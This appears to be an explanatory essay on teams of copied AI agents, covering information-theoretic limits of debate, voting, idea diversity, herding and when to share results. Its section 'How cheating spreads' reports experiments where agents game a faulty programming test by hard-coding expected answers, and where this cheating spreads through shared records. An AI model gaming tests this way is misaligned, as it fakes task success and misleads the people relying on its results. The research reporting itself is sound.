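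Even this record didn't contain everything the agents could have used. On the tenth day, one agent expected a step to take weeks and handed it to another. The second agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written the previous Friday already contained the hard part in a different form. A search of the theorem statements could easily have missed that proof, because the useful part was inside it.

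## When copies start out alike, what do they gain by exchanging ideas?

One agent handed over a hard step of the Fermat proof, and another finished it in two hours. Both had the same weights, so they differed only in what they had done before. Without such a difference, copies have no obvious reason to exchange ideas, because they learned the same things in training and each could have thought of anything another might suggest.

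Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves an exact version of this objection. Let Y be the right answer to a question, S the text that every agent receives, and X₁ to X_K the texts that only agent 1, only agent 2 and so on receive. H is the transcript of everything the agents then write to each other. With I for mutual information, as before,

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

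If the private texts together add no information about the answer beyond what the shared text contains, the discussion adds none either. The agents can build their messages only from the shared text, the private texts and the random draws the software makes when it picks tokens. Every reader already has the shared text, the private texts add nothing to it by assumption, and the random draws are unrelated to the answer. Processing these inputs can't produce information about the answer that they didn't contain.

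Suppose copies A and B discuss the failing speech-recognition system before either has opened a file. They might produce a tidy list of possible causes, but reading their discussion would not change the odds an ideal reasoner gives each one.

A model is not an ideal reasoner, though, so it may do better if it works longer on the same text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts that communication is one way to use that extra computation, and the theorem doesn't compare it with other ways. The theorem also assumes a closed world, in which no agent runs a program or an experiment. Once A opens the log files, it has text that no other copy has seen.

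### Talking or voting

When every copy has the same question and nothing to look up, a simple alternative to exchanging ideas is to have them answer separately and vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 pairings of a model with a test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time. When the same five agents read each other's answers and debated, they were right 71.5% of the time, so debate was less accurate than the vote, and it also took more computation.

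Many reported successes of agent teams look weaker when the single model they are compared with can answer several times. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared with this change.

A simple model explains how debate can do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

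(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a team that starts at 85% falls to 81%. The model assumes that an agent switches equally often however many teammates disagree with it, which is unlikely. Still, it shows why the same kind of discussion can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

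### Eight runs from one starting point

Research differs from an exam because the agents find things out as they go, so even copies with identical instructions soon have different contexts.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran eight agents separately on one programming-contest problem, all with the same model and the same starting point. Each agent repeatedly wrote a program, received a score and tried to improve it. The agents' best scores levelled off at different values, from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computation.

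To see whether the agents were pursuing different ideas, Cai and colleagues showed a language model three programs at a time and had it judge which of two took an approach more like the third's. They used these judgements to place the programs on a map. The eight runs fell into five regions, which Cai and colleagues call *idea basins*, and each run mostly stayed in its own. An agent in a poor basin kept refining its program while another copy, with no more knowledge from training, was already doing much better in a different basin. A message from that copy would help the low-scoring agent.

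### Three agents against thirteen

The best test of how much such messages help is *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built TeamGym. The agents ran the same model with the same tools and instructions, and had no assigned roles or leader. Each had its own context and scratch folder, but they shared a directory with a log, a list of scores, and records of what had worked and what had failed.

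The instructions were meant to keep the agents from all doing the same thing. Each agent claimed a numbered slot and declared an approach that no other agent had claimed. It was supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of its own.

The main task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In a second task, agents packed irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle they could, and the score was the share of the rectangle the shapes filled. In a third, agents had to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The table compares each team's result with the best result from independent agents.

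| Task | Model | Team size | Independent agents | Team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, 72 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing, 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit program, size in bytes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3,160 | 1,957 |

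For the games and the digit program, the number of independent agents equals the team size. The three-hour packing results are the best of 60 single runs and the best of 20 teams of three, so both sides had the same number of agent-hours. The 72-hour results are the best of 12 single runs and the best of only two teams.

It took 13 independent agents to solve as many games as a team of three, and 33 to match a team of five. The independent agents also used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams, respectively. A single agent failed all 64 attempts at one game, LP85, while teams of five solved it in 65% of their attempts. Even when Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, it never finished the game.

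The figures of 13 and 33 depend on very few games. Teams of five only ever solved four of the 25 games, and two of these account for more than four fifths of their score. Sonnet 4.6 is also an old model for this test, which GPT-6 Astra now solves easily. A better model can replace a team on the packing task, as with pandoc. Cai and colleagues' best single run on the same packing task with GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.943, almost the same as the best Sonnet team.

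The digit program is stronger evidence that exchanging ideas helps. The smallest program a person had previously written was 2,461 bytes. None of the independent agents wrote a smaller one in 96 hours, but the team did after about 20 hours.

### One agent's idea, another's program

The log of the best packing run shows how the copies helped each other. Three agents were stuck at scores near 0.80 with methods that placed each piece as low as possible. Agent 1 noticed that this leaves gaps that later pieces can't fill, and suggested placing each piece where it touches the most other pieces. Agent 1's own program for this was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour.

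Agent 2 then rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading agent 1's code. It made the search fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score above 0.90. Agent 3 counted the walls of the box as neighbours too, so that pieces fit snugly into corners. Later refinements brought the score to 0.945.

The original idea wasn't rare. The strongest single agent also tried placing pieces where they touch the most others, and other teams considered searching every orientation but ran into the time limit. This overlap is expected, since copies often think of the same things. But getting an idea to work took skill and luck, and in this team only one agent had to succeed for all of them to benefit.

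### Why passing results on saves time

Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Suppose a task needs several improvements in a row, and agent i would need time X_ij to find improvement j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has found every improvement alone. In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone finds the next one:

T_independent = min over agents of (sum of X_ij over improvements)

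T_team = sum over improvements of (min of X_ij over agents)

Say A needs one hour for the first improvement and five for the second, while B needs four and two. Alone, each takes six hours. If A shares its result after one hour, B can find the second improvement in two more, and the team finishes in three hours.

In this model, the team can never take longer, but only because the model leaves out communication time. In practice, teams started slowly. On the games, independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit program they led for about the first hour. When Park and colleagues made a team of five split the number of moves one agent usually gets, the team did worse than a single agent on both games they tested, since an agent that makes no progress by itself has nothing to share.

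The agents also need to tell improvements from mistakes while they work. In the games, packing and digit tasks, they could see that they had cleared a level or ask for a score at any time. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is officially scored only after the agents have stopped, and the tests they can run beforehand may mislead them. In one task they have to find the largest of several numbers called eigenvalues, but the available test only confirms that a number is an eigenvalue. Across the benchmark, teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.5% for a single agent and 62.4% for the better of two independent agents. The difference between 60.7% and 62.4% is less than two tasks, which is too small to show that communication hurt, but there was no sign that it helped.

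That also fits the model. If the agents can recognize only the finished solution, there is only one improvement to find, and the two formulas give the same time. In that case, a team that submits one answer gives up the second chance that independent agents have.

All these benefits depend on agents still searching in different directions. If five agents follow only two lines of thought between them, they search like two agents. Suppose each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% with five attempts but only 51% with two. The benefits therefore depend heavily on how similar the copies' ideas are to begin with and on whether talking makes them more similar.

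### Do copies have the same ideas?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to many models and measured how similar the answers were by converting each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical lists score 1. One model's answers to the same request typically averaged above 0.8, even with settings that make word choice very random.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In their own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of these compared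 it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

Scientific hypotheses show a similar pattern. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 models 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They measured the variety in a set of hypotheses as an equivalent number of completely different ones. Ten hypotheses from one model were equivalent to about 2.9 different ones in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6 and 3.1. These numbers are probably too low, because hypotheses about the same paper must share much of their wording. Comparing them is more useful, and by this measure, replacing the copies with ten different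 models would add less than one idea.

Models that reason before they answer may produce more varied ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected hypotheses from 26 models and found that those without a reasoning step clustered together, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But every model was less likely than human scientists to propose that two things are unrelated. A tendency like that would be in the weights that the copies share, so discussion among them is unlikely to correct it. If no copy suggests that the backups have nothing to do with the breakdowns, that possibility may go untested.

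All these studies compared answers from models that had not yet done any experiments. Cai and colleagues' eight runs also began alike, but spread over five basins as they worked.

### Agreement without evidence

Communication can undo that spread. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues studied the simplest possible case in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Each agent held one of two meaningless options. One at a time, an agent saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The instructions didn't ask it to agree with anyone. The chance that it picked a given option followed the formula

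P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

where m is the share of agents holding that option minus the share holding the other, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the crowd.

A small majority tends to grow if β is above 1 and shrink if β is below 1. Suppose 550 of 1,000 agents hold the first option, so m is 0.1. If β is 3, the next agent has a 65% chance of picking that option. This is more than the 55% who already hold it, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the chance is only 54%, so the majority tends to shrink.

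*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the largest group in which copies of each model could still reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, but all of these models are now old.

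Following the majority did no harm here because neither option was better, and it may be useful when a team only has to agree on a file name. The agents also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the majority. A research agent does have such evidence, but it may not trust it when hundreds of teammates disagree.

In real work, agents settle on a line of reasoning as well as an answer. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. But they observe that collaborating agents tend to converge on the same ideas too early. They designed a system that works in phases, exploring alternative lines of reasoning and having a team check each promising answer, and it solved 78% of the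 problems.

These results amount to 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems solved. The team of four did better than the independent agents despite any early convergence, so avoiding communication altogether would have been a mistake. The phased system also did more checking, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from keeping the lines of reasoning apart.

### How cheating spreads

A shared record passes on bad methods as easily as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass this test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating. Most of the experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

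Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Vaid offers two explanations. The label "accepted" may work as permission, and the teammate's code shows a method that passes when honest code doesn't. Both seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than as rejected. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

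Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents who read a warning then still cheated.

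This doesn't happen with every model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The teams that Park and colleagues studied made progress because agents adopted whatever scored better. Agents in Vaid's experiments did much the same, but their test rewarded the wrong thing. A team that shares results therefore needs a better check than independent agents do, because one agent that finds a flaw in the check can show it to all the others.

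The habit of cheating was mostly in the context, which limits the harm. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Among fresh copies that took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the rate without exposure.

### When should copies share?

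Sharing early lets everyone use a discovery immediately, but it also draws everyone towards it before they have explored anything else. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lazer and Friedman studied this trade-off in 2007 with simulated researchers. In simulations of this kind, a research approach is a string of yes-or-no choices, such as which tools to use. The value of each choice depends on several of the others, so there are many approaches that no single change can improve, even though a much better one may exist. The researchers change one choice at a time and sometimes copy a more successful neighbour. Groups with frequent copying did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone ended up with the same mediocre approach.

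O'Brien and colleagues added an AI that gives every researcher advice taken from the group's best solutions. Similarly, these groups did well early on, but quickly lost their variety and settled on worse solutions. Such simulations leave out nearly everything about real research, including any understanding of why an approach works. An agent that reads a teammate's reasons can sometimes see how to combine two approaches, as the packing team did.

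Experiments with real agents give some support to waiting. Cai and colleagues tested a schedule in which four agents begin separately. After each has used about 6% of the total budget, the one with the highest score continues alone. At one third and two thirds of the budget, four new agents start with the current agent's files but empty contexts, and the best of them takes over. On a scale where 0 is the worst result on a task and 1 the best, this schedule averaged 0.78 over 13 tasks. With the same total budget, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four independent runs averaged 0.54.

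Both parts of the schedule helped on the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested them separately. A single run scored 0.45. Emptying the context alone raised this to 0.55, trying several continuations alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. A long context apparently keeps an agent on the same approach, so a copy that inherits the files but not the conversation is freer than a full fork to try something else.

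But choosing one winner throws away whatever the other agents learned. In the digit task, one agent on Park and colleagues' team had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970. A rule that kept only the leader would have deleted the longer program. The agent combined its design with a teammate's and reached 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then cut two more bytes. The team had also shared a good basic design very early. The other three agents adopted it within ten minutes of one agent finding it, but they kept their variety by working on different parts of it.

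So the best time to share varies. Lattimer and colleagues found that using one group of ten agents instead of several separate teams can change results by up to 13 points, and that the better choice depends on the task.

The kind of message probably matters as much as its timing, though none of these studies tested this. Copies can share an observation at once, such as the wrong time zone in the log files, because it saves every copy two hours and doesn't favour any explanation of the breakdowns. Sharing a favourite theory is riskier. A's mistaken report about the hardware reduced the team from two independent opinions to one. If B had first worked alone for another day, it might have found the odd machine itself, and its disagreement with A would have given both a reason to check the log.
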